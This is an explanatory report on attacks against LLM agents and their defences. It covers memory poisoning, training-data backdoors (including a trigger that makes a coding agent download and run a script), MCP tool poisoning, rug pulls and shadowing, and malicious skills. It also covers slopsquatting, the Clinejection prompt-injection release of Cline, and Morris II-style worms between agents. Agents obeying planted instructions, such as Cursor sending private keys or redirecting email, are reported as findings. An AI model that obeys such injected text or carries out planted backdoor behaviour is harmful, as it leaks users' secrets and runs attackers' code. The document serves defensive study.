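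To prevent this, a system can store the access rules with each passage and exclude forbidden passages before they reach the model. It must also update the index when permissions change, or someone who has left the finance team may still get answers from its files. Telling the model not to discuss salaries is weaker protection, because the private text is already in the context window.

When an AI system's memory is shared, one person's message can also influence the answers that others receive. Wang and colleagues cite Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace messaging service Slack, which builds up context from a whole channel and serves all its members. Dash and colleagues excluded shared memory from their study, so their results do not measure this risk.

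The vectors can also reveal private text, because they must preserve much of a passage's meaning for retrieval to work. Someone who steals them and has the same embedding model can write a guess, such as a sentence about a planned merger, convert it into a vector and check whether any stored vector is close to it. Models trained to turn vectors back into text can sometimes reconstruct the wording itself, especially for short passages. A company should therefore protect the vectors as carefully as the documents.

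### Provenance, approval, expiry and rollback

A provenance label records where a memory came from, so an agent can treat an address from the user's contact list differently from one in a stranger's email. Dash and colleagues recommend such labels but did not test them. In the MemPoison benchmark, ranking memories by the reliability of their source greatly reduced attacks that combined several records, but had little effect on the other two kinds of attack.

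The origin of a memory can be hard to establish. Microsoft's prefilled prompts enter the assistant as if the user had typed them, so a simple label would mark them as the user's own words. Summaries are also hard to label because they merge several sources. A cautious design could give each summary the label of its least trusted source, but most summaries would be labeled untrusted in an office that receives a lot of outside mail.

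Torres and colleagues tested labels as part of an approval process. In the strictest version, a language model scores each proposed memory on seven criteria, including its source and its potential to change the agent's behaviour. A fixed formula combines the scores, and a second model looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, this version reduced the share of poisoned content that entered memory to an average of 15%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, 77% still entered memory.

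In the researchers' tests, a second check at retrieval kept the overall attack success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and at 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. But the attackers did not adapt to the defence. A memory's source also accounts for only 30% of the combined score, so a harmless-looking memory from an untrusted sender can still pass.

The success of an attack can depend heavily on which model approves memories. In Hermes, where the model decides what to save, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% with GPT-5.4. In another test, where separate memory software decided what to save and Claude only answered using the saved memories, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. However, the Hermes test used harmful medical advice, which a model may recognise more easily than a false email address.

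None of these researchers tested asking users to approve memories. Microsoft recommends that people review their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. Users may notice a strange preference for one company this way, but they have little reason to question a colleague's new address unless the assistant also shows who supplied it. Frequent requests for approval would also interrupt people and might lead them to approve without reading.

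Expiry can limit how long a malicious memory affects an agent, but how well it works depends on how the system chooses what to delete. Wang and colleagues tested a process that forgets less important memories. After 40 rounds of harmless conversation, their attack still succeeded 90% of the time, which they attribute partly to the attacker's ability to make a record look important. A fixed expiry date for every memory from an outside source would be harder to manipulate, but they did not test one. The agent would also lose useful information, and a malicious memory could still redirect a payment before it expired.

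Rollback means returning the store to an earlier state. Results from the MemPoison benchmark suggest that removing poisoned records can work. When Gao and colleagues withheld these records, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, depending on the level of attack. But the researchers knew which records to remove, whereas an investigator would have to find them, along with any copies the agent had made since.

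Restoring a snapshot from before the first bad write would also remove the copies, but it would delete every legitimate memory saved since then. To limit the loss, a system would need to record which earlier memories influenced each new one, so that an administrator could delete a poisoned memory along with those it influenced. Restoring a snapshot also cannot recover a payment or message that the agent has already sent.

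## What can an attacker plant in a model during training?

A developer who discovers a poisoned model cannot delete the poison the way an administrator can delete a poisoned memory, because training spreads the effect of each document across the model's weights. The poison also reaches every product that uses the model.

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The result is often a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A trigger can be a rare string of characters or something ordinary. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers built backdoors that responded to the user's city, to a range of network addresses, or to the language or formality of the request. The agent's standing instructions included the user's location and network address,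 so an attacker might not have to send the victim anything to activate such a backdoor.

### Who can write to each stage of training

Developers train a model in stages. Each stage adjusts the weights from the one before, so the effects of early poisoning have to survive all the later training.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who could supply poison |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very large collections of text, mostly from the web | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page |
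| Instruction tuning | Requests paired with good responses | Contractors and publishers of open datasets |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of responses, with a label on the better one | The people who label the pairs or supply the dataset |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring | The model's own attempts at tasks, which a program scores | Whoever writes the tasks or the scoring program |
| Customer fine-tuning | A customer's own examples | The customer, or anyone whose material ends up in those examples |

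In preference tuning, an attacker can do harm by changing only the labels. One common method trains a reward model, which gives each response a score r, by minimising

−log σ(r(better response) − r(worse response))

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the response labelled "better" scores much higher than the other. If an attacker swaps the labels on requests that contain a trigger, the reward model learns to prefer harmful answers only when the trigger is present. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement learning with rule-based scores has no such labels to swap. An attacker can still target this kind of training if untrusted computers generate the model's attempts.

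Customers can fine-tune some models by uploading examples through the provider's website or API. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of four ways an attacker can alter a model. The others are adding training data, editing the weights directly and distributing an adapter, a small file that modifies a model someone has downloaded. In the paper's experiments, even harmless examples could weaken the safety training of instruction-tuned models, so customers can cause damage without any attacker.

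### Early evidence from web pretraining

An outsider who wants to poison pretraining must get enough text into the corpus, and that text's effect must last through later training stages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) examined both problems in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. For the first, they relied on work by Carlini and colleagues, who had shown that an attacker could time Wikipedia edits to get them into the regular copies of the site that developers download, and who conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the corpus that Zhang and colleagues used, so this route alone could poison up to 0.27% of it.

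Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned training data last through later clean tuning. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then tuned the models on clean instruction and preference data. Three of the four attacks survived. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100% of responses. Another made it repeat its private prompt. A third biased its comparisons of products or facts and needed no trigger, so it could affect every user. The fourth, a jailbreak backdoor, had no measurable effect on safety after the clean tuning.

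The models were small even for 2024, and the researchers used only about 5% of the full corpus. The experiments still showed that developers cannot rely on clean post-training (the stages after pretraining) to remove whatever a model learned from the web.

### The near-constant-number result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged the idea that large models are safer from poisoning. Researchers had usually measured poison as a share of the training data, which makes large models look safer because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

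The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was again to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

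The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens in the response. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

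The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional clean text in their training data. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as corpora grow, attacks become easier because there are more places to plant them.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, as any customer could.

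Gibberish is a mild harm that a user would notice immediately. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the behavior survived realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

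### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger makes a command-line agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The model only has to learn one fixed command, and the attacker can change the script at any time.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent through instruction tuning, preference tuning on safety examples, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They assumed the attacker knows nothing about these later stages.

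The rare-string trigger was a sequence of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company could type without the attacker's involvement. The tests used paths that were not in the poisoned training data, and the backdoor worked on them equally well.

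The researchers generated 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger and counted a prompt as a success if at least one response contained the command. This measure suits an attacker who can wait for many users to supply the trigger. The single-try rate better estimates the danger to one user making one request.

| Model size | Ordinary string, at least 1 success in 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, at least 1 success in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
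|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every try on every prompt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 1.8%, the formula gives about 44%, far above the measured 10.5%. The successes must therefore have clustered on certain prompts or in certain training runs, so repeated tries help an attacker less than the formula implies.

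The gap between the two triggers may also be due to the different tasks in the prompts. The ordinary-string prompts asked for help setting up software, and the paper's example mentions a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. The researchers deliberately kept the rare-string tests free of requests to download or install anything. They report no test of similar setup requests without the company's name, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of the task.

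The poison also worked better when ordinary-looking technical documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact than when sample conversations showed an assistant producing the command. With the ordinary string, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the poison was technical documents and 3.2% when it was sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact.

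Clean post-training did little to remove the strongest backdoor. Its success rate with the ordinary string was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. These rates count commands the model wrote, which a sandbox or permission check might still have stopped from running.

### How much poison each attack used

Document counts are misleading when documents differ in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Hu and colleagues' averaged about 200, so the table converts the budgets into tokens.

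| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | Gibberish after the trigger, before any post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, smallest clearly effective share | Not given | 1 million | Gibberish after the trigger, even after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, main test | About 500,000 | 100 million | Command on 92.7% of prompts (ordinary string) or 10.5% (rare string) |
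| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | Command on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, ordinary string | 250 | 50,000 | No commands |

The main command backdoor used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish backdoor. The gibberish backdoor worked reliably with 420,000 poisoned tokens. With 500,000, the command appeared at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. Making a finished agent take a harmful action seems to require much more poisoned data than making a raw model produce gibberish, although the two studies also differed in their models, data and later training. The failure with 250 short documents does not contradict Souly and colleagues, because those documents contained only about an eighth as much text as theirs.

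### What small models can show about frontier models

Hu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose with model size in their main tests, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Their results show that a backdoor can survive a complete training process and that greater size did not prevent it, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger. Chance also had a large effect. With the ordinary string, the attack's success rate on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84% across three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

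In the main tests, all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so a few extra runs used corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, from the smallest model to the largest. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare string succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the drop for the largest model may be chance. Still, for this kind of behaviour, these runs support neither a steady rise in success with model size nor the idea that an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents at every size.

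Testing on small models can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Other researchers had planted a backdoor in one language and activated it in another, with near-perfect success on larger models. When Li and colleagues tested the attack on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, it failed completely. Frontier developers could test this on large models by planting harmless backdoors in their own training runs and measuring what survives, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. The makers of Gaperon-8B did something similar by training the model to switch from English to French after a particular phrase.

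### Poison in several stages

An attacker might also tamper with more than one stage of training. Sanderson and colleagues studied this with Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models, first planting a jailbreak backdoor during instruction tuning. When they poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse (2%), the backdoor's success rate was above 90%. Preference tuning on clean data then reduced the rate to almost zero.

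When the researchers also poisoned the preference data with the same trigger, the attack became stronger than either part alone. A developer who tested each stage separately might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was harmless. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

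| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages in the second and third rows refer to different datasets, so they do not represent equal numbers of examples, although Sanderson and colleagues describe the rows as two ways to allocate the same total budget of 1.5%. Most of the effect in this test came from the preference data.

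The interaction was clearer with a separate reward model. Poisoning only the instruction data or only the reward model's data had almost no effect, but poisoning both succeeded on the larger models. The researchers conclude that clean preference tuning deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their three-stage test suggests it can do more, because a clean round of preference tuning between the two poisoned stages largely suppressed the first backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not revive it.

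Clean training had much less effect on the command backdoor of Hu and colleagues. One likely reason is that preference tuning for safety teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a jailbreak backdoor. A request to set up software is harmless, so the same training puts little pressure on the model to change its response. The jailbreak that disappeared in the 2024 pretraining study fits this explanation, but the backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted by fine-tuning fit it less easily, because they survived safety training.

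### Images and memorised text

Multimodal models learn from pictures paired with text, and many of these pairs also come from the web. An attacker could publish pictures with misleading captions so that a model learns to associate a logo or a type of document with a false description. The pretraining experiments described here used only text, so their budgets can't be used to estimate how many image-caption pairs such an attack would need. Sanderson and colleagues leave vision-language models to future work.

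A model can also leak its training data when nobody has poisoned it. It learns by raising the probability of the exact text in its training set, and it may memorise passages, especially those repeated often during training. Someone who supplies the beginning of such a passage can sometimes get the model to complete it. The command backdoor also depends on memorisation, because the model has to reproduce the attacker's web address from memory.

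For a company, the risk is greatest when it fine-tunes a model on private material. If the office assistant's developer trained it on the purchasing manager's old emails, the assistant might repeat a supplier's bank details to an employee who has no access to that mailbox. A document store can check permissions before it retrieves a passage, but developers can't set permissions on text stored in a model's weights. Keeping such material out of training and retrieving it only for permitted users is safer.

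### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A capability test measures how well a model performs on a fixed set of tasks. If a share q of its prompts contains the trigger, and the backdoor activates with probability p when it does, then the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n prompts is

1 − (1 − qp)ⁿ

If test prompts never contain the trigger, adding more of them does not help expose the backdoor. Even if one prompt in a million contained the trigger, and the trigger activated the backdoor half the time, a test with 10,000 prompts would have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing it.

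The poison also leaves normal performance almost unchanged. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On ordinary command-line prompts, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors rarely responded to strings that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar string could still miss the backdoor.

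### Filtering and rewriting the data

Filtering out suspicious documents before training may work well against the gibberish attack, because long runs of random tokens are easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues thought toxicity filters might also catch some of their jailbreak examples. But they expected the poison behind the repeated prompts and the biased comparisons to get past most filters, because it was written in ordinary English. The technical documents of Hu and colleagues would be hard to filter for the same reason.

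A filter must also catch nearly all the poison. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and an attacker plants 1,000, a filter that removes 70% of them still leaves 300. Some filters do much worse, such as one that removes examples with a high loss, meaning those the model predicts poorly. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this filter on an older Llama model, using poison that taught the model to refuse certain requests. Discarding half the training data removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding examples at random. The paper suggests that the model had already learned to refuse, so the poisoned refusals did not have a high loss.

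Even a defender who knows the attack in advance may not be able to stop it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that filter or alter the training data, some tuned to the exact attack and target, and concluded that poison can survive such defences.

Rewriting has produced better results. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rephrase every fine-tuning example before training. For each example, the software retrieved similar harmless ones to guide the rewrite. They tested five known backdoor attacks on four models from 2024. The times in the table are for one attack on the largest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

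| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting guided by harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which encourages consistency between the model's layers | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | When the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

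Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely. The proof compares two ways of rewriting but does not guarantee that either removes the poison, and nearly a third of attacks still succeeded. Rewriting a small fine-tuning set takes about a minute, but rewriting a web corpus would require a model to generate billions or trillions of tokens. A faithful rewrite might also preserve a false rule that a document states as fact. Back-translation, which translates text into another language and back, weakened poison that used sentence structure as a trigger but did not fully stop it, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025).

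### Provenance, retraining and trigger search

Hu and colleagues recommend that developers rely more on sources they trust and give less weight to anonymous web pages, but they did not test how much this would help. This approach would exclude useful text, and strangers can edit some trusted sources, such as Wikipedia. If a developer discovers part of an attacker's material, records of where each document came from would still help them find the rest.

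Continued training on clean data weakens a backdoor slowly and unevenly. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then gave it at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. Another approach is to reset some of the model's layers to random values and retrain them. According to the 2025 review, resetting earlier layers may remove more poison but also more of what the model has usefully learned.

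Retraining from scratch without the poisoned documents would remove the backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' clean models never produced the command. But a developer would first have to identify those documents. Pretraining even the 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 high-end processors, and a frontier model would require far more computation.

Trigger search looks for a backdoor in the finished model, so a company that downloads a model's weights can run the search without seeing the training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found strings related in meaning to the trigger of a known backdoored model. None of them activated the backdoor. Such strings are a useful lead, but an investigator still has to find the exact trigger to confirm the behaviour.

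Looking inside the model can also fail to reveal a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined the harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B. Through most of the middle and later layers, detectors still classified the triggered text as English, although the model was about to answer in French, so a defence that searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

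Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because their backdoor must produce a command whatever its trigger. A rule against running downloaded scripts would stop this attack, though it would also block many legitimate installers. The rule would not stop a backdoored coding agent from adding subtle security holes to the software it writes, a behaviour the researchers did not try to plant.

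## What does an agent take on trust from tools, skills, packages and other agents?

A company with an uncompromised model can still connect hostile components to it. Agents use tools, skills and software packages from outside suppliers, and some exchange messages with other agents. Each of these can bring in code that the computer runs, text that the model reads, or both. The usual supply-chain controls are designed for code and are weaker when the harmful part is plain English.

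### How an agent learns what a tool does

A model normally chooses tools without seeing their code, so it relies on descriptions written by the tools' suppliers. When an agent connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools, the software around the model requests a list of the available tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts, and the software adds these to the model's context window. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the model reads the descriptions as trusted context before it decides what to send to a tool.

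Suppose the purchasing manager adds a currency converter to the office assistant. The converter's description then appears in the model's context alongside the developer's instructions, even during tasks that don't involve currency conversion. The tool's supplier can therefore usually count on the model reading the description, whereas an attacker who sends a hostile email depends on the assistant retrieving it.

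A dishonest supplier can hide instructions in a tool's description, which security researchers call tool poisoning. In a rug pull, the supplier offers a harmless description, waits for the user to approve the tool and then replaces the text. In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another. For example, the converter's description could contain a false rule about where the assistant's email tool must send messages.

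Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) described all three attacks. The security company gave the coding assistant Cursor a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a configuration file and a private key and to pass their contents in an extra input field. Cursor complied, and the server received the secrets in an ordinary tool call, so the attacker needed no other way to get them out. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input.

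For the shadowing demonstration, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to their own server with the adding tool. The adding tool's hostile description gave a false technical reason for sending all email to one address. Cursor sent every message there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack works even if the agent never calls the adding tool, so an investigator who checked only which tools the agent had used might see only the trusted one.

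These demonstrations used a single product and produced no success rates. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, or 9,720 combinations. The attack success rate was 22.9%. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was a tool call that the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted the attacker's server, and in the other 12.1% the researchers verified that a secret had leaked. That comes to about 256 verified leaks, under 3% of all combinations. The researchers also audited the frameworks' code and found no intentional defence against tool poisoning in any framework.

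Using a more capable model may not make an agent safer. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real MCP servers, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. This may be because they are better at following a tool's instructions, including hostile ones.

### Poisoned and changed descriptions on public servers

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for such attacks in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers that listed 21,643 entries in August 2026. He obtained source code for 14,353 servers and scanned it for wording typical of published attacks, such as instructions to hide an action from the user. He found no poisoned descriptions.

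When a search finds no cases among n servers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Kraishan used is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

This gives an upper limit of 0.027% for 14,353 servers, but the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Counting only those 4,238 raises the upper limit to about 0.09%. Openly poisoned descriptions seem to be rare in this registry either way, but the scanner could not detect instructions in disguised or unfamiliar wording.

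In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 live MCP servers and flagged 47 of them, or 11%, for tool poisoning, a much higher figure than the census found. But his category was much broader, because his tests also checked whether a server's tool list changed without notice and whether a stranger could plant a false tool definition. Some of the 47 may therefore have been vulnerable without having been attacked. The two studies also covered different servers, so the higher figure does not contradict the census.

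Servers in the registry often change after publication. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 41%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most such changes are probably harmless edits. More worryingly, 370 servers kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can tell a routine move from a takeover.

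A rug pull would be even harder to find, because the registry stores only a general description of each server and no tool descriptions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, adds that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

### Skills

A skill is a folder of reusable instructions for an agent, often with code. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a description of when to use the skill, and the instructions, which can include commands. A skill for the office assistant might explain how the company compares quotes and include a script that calculates the totals. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025, and other agents soon adopted them. An MCP server often runs on somebody else's computer, but a skill's scripts run on the user's own, usually with all of the user's permissions.

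For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the prose. They then ran each suspicious skill several times in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, and recorded its files, system calls and network traffic. Two researchers independently reviewed every skill that behaved suspiciously.

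| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by both reviewers | 157 |

The confirmed malicious skills make up 0.16% of the sample. One attacker was behind 54% of them, mostly imitations of well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The true share is higher, though it is unclear by how much. The researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed. About 2% were attacks the test had missed, which suggests roughly 80 missed attacks among all 4,130. Another 93% contained triggers that had not activated within the 60-second limit, and the researchers do not report how many of these were malicious. They also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

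Of the 632 separate problems in the malicious skills, 84% were in SKILL.md. That file can also contain commands, such as one that downloads and runs a script, so these problems were not necessarily all attempts to persuade the model. About a third of the 632 problems were attacks on the agent's instructions or context. In 110 skills, the attacker used downloaded code without trying to override the agent's instructions. In 16, the attacker tried to override the instructions without using downloaded code, and in 8 the attacker did both.

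Other counts depend heavily on the registry and the date. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among 150,108 from seven registries, or 0.27%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 in OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, making up about 20% of its contents. ClawHub must have held only about 4,000 skills at the time, few enough for one campaign to account for a large part of the registry. By March 2026 it held over 30,000, so the same 800 would have been less than 3%.

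Most known attacks are not very inventive. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a few large campaigns that mostly used familiar supply-chain methods. One of the more unusual skills added itself to the agent's start-up routine, so every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

Agents do not reliably reject malicious skills. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used automated testing to reword ten known examples for OpenClaw. It found working variants of all ten when the agent ran on Kimi K2.5 and of nine when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

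### Packages and model files

Coding agents also install packages, which are ready-made software from public registries such as npm and PyPI. Installing a package can run code immediately. A language model may recommend a package that does not exist, because it generates a plausible name without looking it up. If an attacker registers that name first, the agent installs the attacker's software. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

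In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues tested models that are now out of date and found that about a fifth of the packages they recommended did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In 2023, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that models had invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these may have come from automated systems that copy everything in a registry. As of July 2026, no attack using this method had been reported.

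Checking whether a package exists is not enough protection, because an attacker can register an invented name. Installation then succeeds instead of failing and showing the user an error.

Some model files can also run code as soon as someone opens them. Developers have often saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores steps for rebuilding objects. These steps can include function calls, so a malicious file can run an attacker's commands. Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only the model's numbers and a description of their layout. They prevent this attack but do not remove a backdoor created by poisoned training data, because that backdoor is in the numbers themselves.

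### The unauthorised Cline release

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular open-source coding agent. The security researcher Adnan Khan had found a way to do this and explained it in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added an AI agent to their GitHub project to sort issue reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. Every new report started the agent, which could run commands and whose prompt included the report's title (Willison, 2026). A stranger could therefore put instructions in a title and have the agent carry them out.

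The attacker still had to obtain the tokens that Cline used to publish its software. Khan's route used a cache, a store of files that the project's automated jobs reuse. An attacker could make the sorting agent plant hostile files there, and the jobs that published Cline's nightly test versions would later use them. Those jobs had tokens that an attacker could also use to publish production releases.

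On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, according to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw. In its post-mortem, excerpted by skybrian (2026) in *Postmortem*, Cline described OpenClaw as a legitimate project and denied that the release delivered malicious code. But users had not asked for a second agent on their computers, and the same kind of script could have installed malware.

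The maintainers had published a corrected version by 11:23 a.m. Before then, there were about 4,000 downloads, according to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. The number of affected computers is less certain, despite that title, because one download does not always mean one installation.

The timing suggests a further mistake, which was leaving stolen credentials valid after the flaw was closed. Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February, which he also gives as the last day it was open, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates its exploitation to eight days later. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attacker had noticed and used Khan's test before Khan published his account. The attacker therefore probably stole the token before the maintainers removed the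 sorting agent, and the token still worked on 17 February.

### Hostile messages between agents

When one agent sends a message to another, the text enters the second agent's context window like any other input. Suppose the office assistant reads a hostile email and includes part of it in a message to the finance team's assistant. The finance assistant receives the message from a colleague's account, with no sign that a stranger wrote some of it. If the hostile text contains instructions to copy it into further messages, it can spread without the attacker doing anything more.

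Suppose each compromised agent sends the text to m others, and each of these obeys it and passes it on with probability p. One compromised agent then leads on average to

R = m × p

new ones. The attack grows as long as R is above 1. If p is 5%, each agent must reach more than 20 others. A low success rate can therefore be enough in a company where assistants send many messages, but not where each one writes to only a few others.

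Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a prompt of this kind in 2024 and named it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. In the laboratory, a hostile email entered the document store of an email assistant that used RAG. When the assistant later retrieved the email to write a reply, it copied the hostile text into the reply, along with private data. The recipient's assistant stored the reply, and the process could start again. The experiment used assistants built for the test and models that are now out of date, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

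Newer evidence on attacks between agents is scarce. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents, up to July 2026. Only 4 were mainly about attacks between agents, compared with 19 about skills and other parts of the supply chain. Brodt and colleagues' count of attacks that spread also includes spread to other applications and users. Neither count measures how likely a hostile message is to pass from one current agent to the next. Researchers have begun to adapt system-level defences to this problem, including multi-agent versions of CaMeL, a design that limits what untrusted data can influence.

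### What supply-chain controls miss in prose

Software companies already have ways to check what they install. These work less well on natural language.

| Control | What it can stop | Harmful prose that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Changes to a file after its publisher signed it | Hostile text from the publisher |
| Pinned versions | Changes after the user approved a version | Text that was already hostile when the user approved it |
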